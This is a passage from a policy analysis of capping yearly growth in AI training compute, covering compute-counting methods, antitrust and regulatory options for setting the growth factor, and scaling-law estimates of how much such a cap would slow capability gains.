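| Average gap between the two main methods | 1.4 times | 15 months | 5.8 months |

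Of the two methods in the last row, one estimates compute from the model's size and training data, and the other from the chips and how long they ran. Erben and colleagues found the 1.4-fold gap in 23 pairs of estimates, and they recommend that developers report both estimates and take the geometric mean. Under a growth cap, the regulator would also have to require the same method every year, or a developer could gain months of growth by switching.

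Errors can also add up between two reports. If a developer overstates its base-year run and understates the next one, both within the EU's 30 percent margin, it could report a doubling when its compute actually grew 3.7 times. On a fixed schedule this advantage does not build up, because every later limit depends on the same C₀.

Of the three definitions, the EU's is probably the best starting point for a cap because it includes post-training and a developer can apply it mostly from its own records. Its 30 percent error margin would have to shrink to a few percent. That should be feasible for finished runs, since the Commission set the margin at 30 percent partly to allow for estimates made before training ends.

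The European Commission also expects to revise its guidelines as technology changes. Whoever revises the counting rules for a growth cap would need to recalculate C₀ and the compute used in earlier runs at the same time. Otherwise a new definition could loosen or tighten the cap even if the growth factor stayed the same. Developers would therefore have to keep the underlying records of old training runs for as long as the cap lasted.

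## Who could set the growth factor and revise it?

The companies that train the largest models could agree on a growth factor among themselves. A national regulator or an international body could impose one, or a legislature could write a schedule of yearly limits into law. Choosing the first number is largely a matter of political bargaining. Revising it takes more skill, because the right number depends on how fast training methods improve, and that pace can change within months.

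### An agreement among the companies

OpenAI proposed an agreement of this kind in February 2023. The companies know their own training compute, plans and unpublished research, so a few executives could revise a growth factor in weeks. The obstacle is antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from making deals like this.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", including price-fixing and joint limits on output, without considering the justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause would look like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing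 and releasing products.

A growth cap is milder than a pause. Developers could still release as many models as they liked, and a judge might see the cap as a limit on one input. But customers would wait longer for better models because of an agreement among rivals, so a cap could easily face the same objection as a pause.

The legal risk also depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and the others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk, but a company that holds back alone achieves little. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend,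 although one company's failed test still holds back the others' products.

A growth cap might do slightly better in the auditor version. With separate limits, nothing one company does changes what another may train. A shared limit based on the industry's largest run would tie the companies together again. Either way, a plaintiff would use the same features that make an agreement work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, to prove that it existed.

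Courts may not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding among its members because competing on price would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, whose risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the deal. A company would still risk years of litigation, damages of three times the proven loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

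In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

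On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint doesn't rely on leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer. They treat his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking the government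 for regulation.

The complaint is weaker than a case against a real growth cap would be. Several executives said in public that the industry should slow down, but none named a rate, and similar opinions don't amount to a contract. If the same companies had agreed to at most double the compute of their largest training runs each year, the plaintiffs could have shown a jury definite terms.

Few people in Washington want to grant the exemption. Senators tried earlier in 2026 to add a narrow one to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had enacted none when the subscribers sued. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission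 (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

Critics of the industry agree with the administration here. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they also propose a structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. His suspicion is reasonable for a growth cap with separate limits, which would keep the leader ahead.

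The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help, such as a "business review letter" in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that, after the engineers' case, agencies may weigh safety against competition at all. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many people answered, so this is only a sample of expert opinion.

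The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They could use the revision to give such guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work through existing routes than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of sharing test results, but an agreement on how fast each company may increase its training compute is much closer to what the law forbids. The Justice Department also uses a review letter to tell a company only what the Department itself intends to do, so a letter would not have stopped four subscribers from suing.

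An exemption passed by Congress could protect the companies from private suits too. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests modeling one on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. But a joint limit on growth would restrict competition much more than sharing information does, and Congress would have to explicitly permit it.

Developers would have even less legal certainty in Europe. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. Companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the general exception, which requires, among other things, that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Constantin notes that the EU has since created only one soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability. The European Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, but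 that guidance wouldn't bind national courts. A worldwide agreement among developers would therefore need more than an American waiver.

Even with permission, the companies would be poorly suited to control the growth factor, because they would be revising a limit on their own growth under pressure from investors, and no outsider could overrule them. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with anyone. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, so the companies could lobby together for a growth cap far more safely than they could adopt one themselves.

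### A national regulator

Regulators already have some power to change compute thresholds, and the European Commission's is the strongest. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission does so through a "delegated act", a short law that it writes after consulting experts from the member states. The new threshold takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend this period to six months.

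That procedure would suit a growth factor well because specialists propose the change, elected politicians can block it, and nobody has to reopen the whole law. But the Commission can't use its present power to introduce a cap, because the threshold only triggers extra duties. EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a law for the Parliament and the Council, and a maximum rate of growth would surely count as one. The Parliament and the Council would have to create the cap first, and could then let the Commission adjust it.

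California's power is weaker because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must advise the legislature on whether to update the definition, but changing the threshold requires a new law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The office could point out that a threshold was out of date, but the legislature would most likely have to change it. Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use.

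The US government briefly had a more flexible arrangement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and told the Secretary of Commerce to update that figure regularly. The Secretary could do so without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, also without a vote. A growth factor that one official can revise alone may be just as easy to abolish.

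Nobody in the federal government can currently set or revise the growth factor, and the White House doesn't appear to want anyone to have that power. Its 2026 legislative framework, not yet enacted, would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, which went further than Trump's executive order on AI (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Amodei's November outline for legislation added speed limits and pacing.

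In September the administration chose self-regulation instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They endorsed internal safety controls, a dedicated team to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee of each company's board (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). None of these measures limits compute or the pace of development.

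The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. They could discuss a growth factor there, but the White House's support does not exempt them from antitrust law. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" without describing any. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

Sacks objects more specifically to a regulator, calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licenses, and predicting long queues of models waiting for approval (Fortune (2026)). This is a good objection to licensing every model, but it applies much less to a growth cap, because a developer that stays under a published limit doesn't need permission to begin.

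A US regulator would need explicit authority from Congress. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, so no agency could rely on an older law to impose a growth cap. Congress would also have to exempt revisions from some of the ordinary procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and answers them. This often takes more than a year, so an agency that revised the growth factor annually would have to start each revision before the previous one took effect.

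Technical knowledge is easier to acquire. Inspectors could demand the records that companies already keep, and a national regulator can punish false answers, which an auditor hired by the companies can't do. The regulator would have more trouble judging unpublished research, because the people best able to judge it mostly work for the developers.

### An international body

OpenAI's founders compared their proposed organization to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is a better model for checking compliance with a cap than for setting one. The agency checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it doesn't decide how many reactors they may build or how quickly. Its 35-country board settles most questions by simple majority and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

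Changing the agency's rules is slow. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in its General Conference, and then two-thirds of all member states must ratify it. In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the board, but it had still not come into force a quarter of a century later. If changing a growth factor required a treaty amendment like this, the first factor set would in practice be permanent.

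Advocates of an international limit on AI have drafted treaties. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published one that would ban AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute and commit members to negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a longer one in 2025, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until superintelligence could be developed safely. Both treaties would impose a fixed ceiling, which members would ordinarily revise downward as better methods made smaller runs more dangerous. Under a growth cap, members would also have to agree on how fast to raise the ceiling.

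The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, so the body that sets the growth factor might have to last that long. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2028, 2032 and 2036 before then, and a candidate who opposes the cap could win any of them.

The drafts are starting points for negotiators, so treaties already in force are a better guide to voting rules. The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which set a schedule for phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members meet every year and can tighten the schedule without writing a new treaty. They try for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of both the developing countries and the other members. The decision binds even members that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal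 notification.

Setting a growth factor this way would take at most about 18 months, with up to a year's wait for the next meeting followed by the six months. But the United States and China would be very unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a technology they both consider vital to their security. Each would probably demand a veto, and what happens when they disagree would then matter more than the size of the majority required.

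Suppose the treaty starts with an annual growth factor of 2 and the two governments can't agree on a revision for three years. If the old factor stays in force, the largest permitted training run grows eightfold. This favors whichever country wants faster growth, since it can veto any cut. If each year's increase needs a new vote, the limit stays where it was, which favors the country that wants slower growth. If the cap expires without a vote, there is no limit, which favors anyone who wants the treaty to fail.

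Of the three options, both governments are most likely to sign the one that keeps the old factor, because it would not give either one the power to stop all growth. However, the starting factor would have to be low enough to remain acceptable through a long deadlock.

An international body would also depend on its members for information. Members might refuse to show inspectors their military projects, and they would argue over the nationality of the body's technical staff. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline requires far less trust than a shared limit with inspections.

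### A schedule written into law

A legislature could also fix the whole schedule in advance, for example by letting the limit double every year until 2036. Developers order chips, buildings and electricity years ahead, and a fixed schedule would tell them how much training compute they could use when these arrive. Anyone could calculate the limit for a given year. Lobbyists would fight mainly over the original law, and less over later amendments, instead of fighting over a new limit every year.

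A fixed schedule also makes the promise more believable. An official who can loosen the cap will face growing pressure to do so, because the compute overhang makes the cap harder to maintain each year. Similarly, a central bank that promises low inflation is always tempted to allow a little more to help the economy today, and if people expect it to give in, the promise loses much of its effect.

A fixed schedule is weak because lawmakers in 2026 can't know how fast methods will improve in 2031. Suppose a government wants effective compute, which includes the gain from better methods, to grow sixfold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, the government can let training compute double each year. If AI systems doing research then raise the gain from methods to sixfold a year, training compute must stop growing to meet the target. Until somebody changes the growth factor, effective compute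 grows 12-fold a year, and after t years at that rate it is 2ᵗ times what the government intended.

The table applies this example to the four kinds of authority. The times are assumptions based on the procedures above and on a legislature taking two years to pass a bill.

| Authority | Legal power today | Technical knowledge | Time to change the factor | Excess effective compute by then | Main source of pressure |
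|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | None, and an agreement risks antitrust suits | Best | 3 months | 1.2-fold | Investors and rivals |
| National regulator | Can change some thresholds, but can't cap growth | Good if it can demand records | 1 year | 2-fold | The government of the day, and the industry |
| International body | None | Depends on its members | 18 months | 2.8-fold | The most powerful members |
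| Legislature with a fixed schedule | Can create a cap | Weakest | 2 years | 4-fold | Elections and lobbying, mostly while a bill is open |

The differences in speed are large but not decisive. A company agreement would let effective compute grow to 1.2 times the intended level, compared with four times under a law, but only if the companies actually lowered the growth factor, which would cost them money.

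Lawmakers can combine a fixed schedule with some discretion, as Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 does for greenhouse gases. The government sets legal limits on emissions for five-year periods, about twelve years before each period starts, which gives companies long notice. An independent committee of experts recommends the figures, Parliament approves them, and a minister who departs from the committee's advice must publish the reasons.

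Twelve years is far too long for AI, but the same division of work could operate on a shorter cycle. A legislature could set a default growth factor in law, say 1.6, and a permitted range, say 1 to 2. An expert body could move the factor within that range. If the body missed a deadline or couldn't agree, the default would apply. Only the legislature could go outside the range or abolish the cap.

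There is a good case for letting the experts lower the factor faster than they raise it, because a developer can make up a delayed training run once the limit returns to its schedule, but nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model once it has been stolen or published. A cut could take effect immediately for runs that haven't started, which would also stop developers from rushing to begin a large run before the cut applied. An increase could require several months' notice.

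Such a body could become too cautious, because the public would blame it for an accident in a model it had allowed, but hardly anyone would blame it for a medicine that its limits delayed by two years. Drug regulators face the same imbalance. One remedy is to make each cut to the growth factor lapse after six months unless the legislature, or a larger majority of the experts, confirms it. If the experts wrongly cut a yearly doubling to no growth for six months, the limit would be about 29 percent below schedule at the end of that period, a real but temporary setback for developers.

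A formula could replace some of the experts' judgment. If G is the intended yearly growth in effective compute and a is the yearly gain from better methods, the growth factor for training compute is

g = G / a

The law would fix G, and the setter would only have to measure a. This would still take judgment, because present estimates put a between about 2.8 and 4. With G at 6, the permitted growth factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.1. After three years, the largest training run allowed under the higher factor would be nearly three times as large as under the lower one.

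### What the setter would need to know each year

Most of the necessary figures already exist somewhere, but no single institution has them all.

| Yearly figure | Who is best placed to supply it | What the setter would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in each developer's largest runs, counted in the same way as before | Developers, with outside verification | To see whether anyone exceeded the limit |
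| Size and timing of planned runs | Developers | To see whether the cap will slow anyone next year |
| Gain from better training methods | Developers and independent researchers | To convert training compute into effective compute |
| Scores of the best models on a fixed set of tests | Evaluators | To check whether capability is rising at the intended pace |
| Usable chip capacity | Chipmakers and cloud companies | To estimate the jump if the cap ended |
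| Time that safety tests took, and tests left unfinished | Evaluators | To judge whether testers are keeping up |
| Largest runs by developers outside the cap | Governments and independent researchers | To judge how soon outsiders could catch up |

Data on planned training runs and chip capacity are the easiest to collect, because companies need those figures to order equipment. They are also commercially sensitive, and publishing each developer's plans would give competitors the kind of information that antitrust law discourages them from exchanging. The setter could publish industry totals and its reasons for the growth factor while keeping individual plans confidential.

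The gain from better methods, a, is the hardest to measure. Independent researchers estimate it from published models, but developers are revealing less about those models. A developer could measure it directly by retraining an older model with this year's methods and recording how much less compute it needs to reach the same score. The setter could require each large developer to run this test every year on a model and a set of problems of the setter's choosing. Developers would have an incentive to understate the gain, since a lower estimate produces a higher growth factor for everyone. Inspectors would therefore need access to the code and to some of the people who wrote it.

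## How much would a cap slow the growth of capability?

If training methods stopped improving, a cap that let compute double each year would more than double the wait for any given gain in capability, compared with growth of 4.5 times a year. A cap of 1.58 times a year would more than triple it. Methods would keep improving under a cap on compute, but holding them fixed isolates the cap's effect. These waits follow arithmetically from the growth rates, but the size of the yearly gains is harder to estimate, because compute has a well-studied effect on how accurately a model predicts text and a much looser one on what the model can do.

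### From compute to prediction error

Researchers measure a language model's error, or loss, from the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a large amount of text. At a loss of 1.86, the model gives the right token a typical probability of about 16 percent. (Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested in November 2026, puts the same quantity on a different scale.)

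The best-known formula for this error comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find out how to split a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data, and fitted the results to

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra error from having limited data. A and B set the size of those two errors, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. People call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model that tested it. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had a quarter of the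 parameters and about four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The published exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published numbers less accurate. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, with a standard error of about 0.02 on each exponent.

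To find the effect of compute alone, suppose the developer always splits it in the best way. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so for a given C, a model with 1 percent more parameters has to train on about 1 percent fewer tokens. That change cuts the second term by α percent and raises the third by β percent. At the best split the two effects cancel:

α · A/Nᵅ = β · B/Dᵝ

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows. Combining this condition with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows in proportion to C raised to the power β/(α + β), and the best D in proportion to C raised to the power α/(α + β). Putting these back into the formula gives both terms the same exponent:

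L − E = K / Cᵞ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is a constant, and L − E is the reducible error, which more compute can remove. With the 2024 values, γ is 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714, or about 0.18. The unrounded 2022 values give 0.155.

If compute grows 4.5-fold in a year, the reducible error falls by about 24 percent (4.5^−0.18 ≈ 0.76). If compute grows 1.58-fold, the error falls by about 8 percent. With the 2022 exponents, the cuts would be 21 and 7 percent, so the choice of fit makes little difference to the comparison.

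### How long would a given model take?

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a training run M times as large as today's is log M / log g years away. For growth without a cap, the table uses a factor of 4.5, the middle of the usual four- to fivefold estimate.

| Growth factor | Yearly cut in reducible error | Years to a run 10 times as large | Years to a run 100 times as large | Delay to the 100-fold run |
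|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (no cap) | 24% | 1.5 | 3.1 | none |
| 3 | 18% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 12% | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.6 years |
| 1.58 | 8% | 5.0 | 10 | 7.0 years |
| 1.3 | 5% | 8.8 | 18 | 14 years |

The delays don't depend on the Chinchilla formula. If methods stay the same, a model built with a given amount of compute has the same abilities whenever somebody trains it. An ability that takes 100 times today's compute would therefore arrive 3.6 years late under a cap that lets compute double each year, whether the ability improves smoothly with compute or appears all at once.

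The delay builds up gradually. Each year under a cap of 2 puts the largest run about six and a half months further behind where it would have been without the cap. Under a cap of 1.58, each year adds a little over eight months. An ability that needs only twice today's compute would arrive about six months later under a cap of 2. A cap adopted shortly before a danger appears would therefore delay it very little.

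The delays are also shorter if compute would have grown more slowly even without a cap, as the few public estimates since 2025 suggest. If the uncapped rate is now threefold a year, a cap that lets compute double each year would delay the 100-fold run by about 2.5 years instead of 3.6.

### Does the formula still hold?

The Chinchilla training runs were tiny by today's standards. A run combining the largest model (16 billion parameters) with the most training data (500 billion tokens) would have taken less than 5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate, GPT-6 Astra, took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 20,000 times as much.

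If the 2024 fit holds at 10²⁷ FLOP, the best possible model at that scale has an irreducible error of 1.82 and a reducible error of only about 0.04. The standard error on the irreducible part is 0.03, nearly as large as the error that more compute could still remove. The percentages in the table are therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much error is left to remove.

Research since 2025 supports the general shape of the formula but has found several faults in it. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to the smaller Chinchilla runs predicted the loss of the larger ones with an average error of 1.34 percent. A formula that allowed for some curvature reduced the error to 0.79 percent. Both errors are larger than the effect of a full year of 4.5-fold compute growth, which at 10²⁷ FLOP would lower the total loss by only about 0.5 percent.

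*Skaling* (2026) traces part of the problem to the way the formula adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent. On one large set of runs, adding a term that links the two cut the error in predicting bigger models to about a third, though it hardly helped with the most distant predictions. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds the same fault when data are scarce, in experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Scarcity could matter at the frontier, since under the 2024 fit a run of 10²⁷ FLOP should use about 50 trillion tokens, and a run 100 times larger should use more than nine times as many. If developers can't find that much good text, extra compute will improve capability less than the formula implies, and a cap will slow capability growth less.

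The exponent of 0.18 isn't directly comparable with the one in the first scaling laws for language models, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports as only 0.050. The older exponent describes how the total loss falls with compute, including the part that no amount of compute can remove. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving out the irreducible term makes exponents look far too small and fits the data worse. It also recommends replacing the Chinchilla formula with a small neural network fitted to the same kind of data, which would predict better but leave a regulator without a simple rule.

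Many developers also train smaller models on far more data than the formula recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The formula's best split is around 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed budget. If developers keep their own ratio of tokens to parameters constant as their models grow, the exponent stays close to 0.18.

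Developers could change the ratio under a cap. By the 2024 fit, a developer that uses ten times the best ratio at 10²⁷ FLOP has a reducible error about 8 percent higher than necessary. Returning to the best ratio would lower the error as much as increasing compute 1.58-fold, which is a full year's growth under the 0.2 OOMs/year target. The developer could do this only once, and its model would then cost about three times as much to run per token.

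### Why a lower error is a poor guide to ability

By the same fit, two models trained optimally with the compute of GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have losses of about 1.99 and 1.90. That is a difference of less than 5 percent, yet GPT-4 could do many things that GPT-3 could not. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy or impossible to predict, so it changes little when a model gets better at the few that depend on following an argument or finding a bug.

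Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, come closer to measuring ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released up to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. It finds that, after allowing for release date and developer, tenfold more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. A 4.5-fold increase in compute would raise a score of 50 percent, corrected for guessing, to about 63 percent, a doubling would raise it to 56, and a 1.58-fold increase to 54. A model that already scores 90 percent would gain only one to four points from the same increases, because it gets few questions wrong.

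Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models in that study, but only 32 percent of the differences among all 809. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Under a cap that let compute double each year, a 41-fold increase would take more than five years. The best models therefore depend heavily on compute, but a model's training compute is a weak predictor of its performance.

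### What does compute add to a broad index?

A single benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, and that the score is an S-shaped function of the gap between them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

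On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ho and his co-authors estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training method. Converted to index points, their estimate is that tenfold more compute adds about 9 points on average, and between 7 and 11 depending on the generation. At that rate, increasing compute 4.5 times a year adds about 6 points a year. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and better methods account for most of the difference.

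Three generations of open models are weak evidence for a rule about the frontier. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) warns that each family of models has its own slope, and that researchers often have only three to five models from which to estimate it. Closed models would be more relevant, but a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that there is much less data on their compute.

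The slope may also flatten. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the three Llama 3.1 models score 115, 125 and 129. The first step up in size took about nine times the compute and added 10 points, while the second took about six times and added only 3.5. Meta trained all three on the same data, which was far more than the most compute-efficient amount for the smallest model. The first step reduced this imbalance between data and model size more than the second did, which probably explains some of the flattening.

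GPT-5 is a clear exception to any rule that predicts capability from training compute. It scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although it probably took less compute to train. On the average Llama slope, a 12-point gain would have required more than 20 times as much compute.

### What does compute add to the length of tasks?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on 228 software tasks with known human completion times. It measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months.

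Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much of that comes from training compute. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.45. One shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each group of results, or 95 percent after they adjusted for how far each model was from the best split of compute between model size and data. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, though gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models.

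Ho and his colleagues linked their capability scale to METR's results with an R² of 0.85. Combined with their average compute slope, that link implies a second estimate of the exponent, about 0.62. The table gives the yearly effect of compute on both measures. For the index, it shows the spread across the Llama generations, and for task length, it shows the results for both exponents.

| Growth factor | Index points added per year | Yearly growth in task length |
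|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (no cap) | 6.0 (4.3 to 7.2) | 2.0 to 2.5 times |
| 3 | 4.4 (3.1 to 5.2) | 1.6 to 2.0 times |
| 2 | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.3) | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| 1.58 | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.2) | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 1.3 | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.2) | 1.1 to 1.2 times |

Training a model to complete tasks ten times as long as today's would take 41 to 160 times the compute. With methods fixed, developers would reach that amount in 2.5 to 3.4 years if compute grew 4.5-fold a year, 5.4 to 7.3 years if it doubled each year, and 8 to 11 years if it grew 1.58-fold a year.

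Whitfill and colleagues also forecast how much a slowdown in compute growth for lack of money would delay progress, using OpenAI's own spending projections. Models would first complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The forecast assumes that slower compute growth also slows the discovery of better methods, because researchers have less compute for experiments. A cap on the largest run would not restrict those experiments, so it would probably cause a shorter delay than a general compute shortage of the same severity.

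### Do abilities appear gradually or suddenly?

Two groups of researchers argued in 2022 that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow and can't be predicted from smaller models. Others replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If its success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 to 99 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 12 to 36 to 82 percent, which would look like a sudden jump to someone who looked only at finished tasks.

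The scoring argument is mathematically correct but offers limited reassurance. An attacker who needs 20 steps to enter a network must also get all 20 right, so the jump in completed attacks would be real even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, found mostly gradual gains. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of the output of 41 models on over 6,000 kinds of text-based work. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of acceptable results rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long, so improvement didn't spread suddenly from short tasks to long ones.

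The study is good evidence about office work but weaker evidence about dangerous abilities. Its researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would save at least a tenth of the time. This excluded tasks that models were very bad at, where a sudden gain would be most visible. Success also drops much more steeply with task length on METR's software tasks than in this study. Hacking is probably more like those software tasks than like writing a memo, since one wrong step can ruin the whole attempt.

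Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models did better on both short and long tasks. If the same is true at the frontier, a cap on compute would slow progress on long, independent work less than the fits to METR's data suggest. The comparison is rough, however, because it groups models by whether they have more or fewer than 100 billion parameters, not by training compute.

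### Reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla formula describes models that learn to predict text, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists scaling laws for newer kinds of training among the field's open problems. It also notes that the exponents seem to depend more on the data than on a model's architecture. The exponent for pre-training may therefore hold as architectures change, but it may not apply to reinforcement learning, which also changes the data because the model learns from its own attempts.

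Gains from reinforcement learning may also be less smooth. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has to write about a thousand solutions for each success it can learn from. If better pre-training raises its success rate to one in ten, the same compute yields a hundred times as many successes. Extra compute could therefore achieve little for a long time and then a great deal, until the model solves nearly all the problems and has little left to learn from them.

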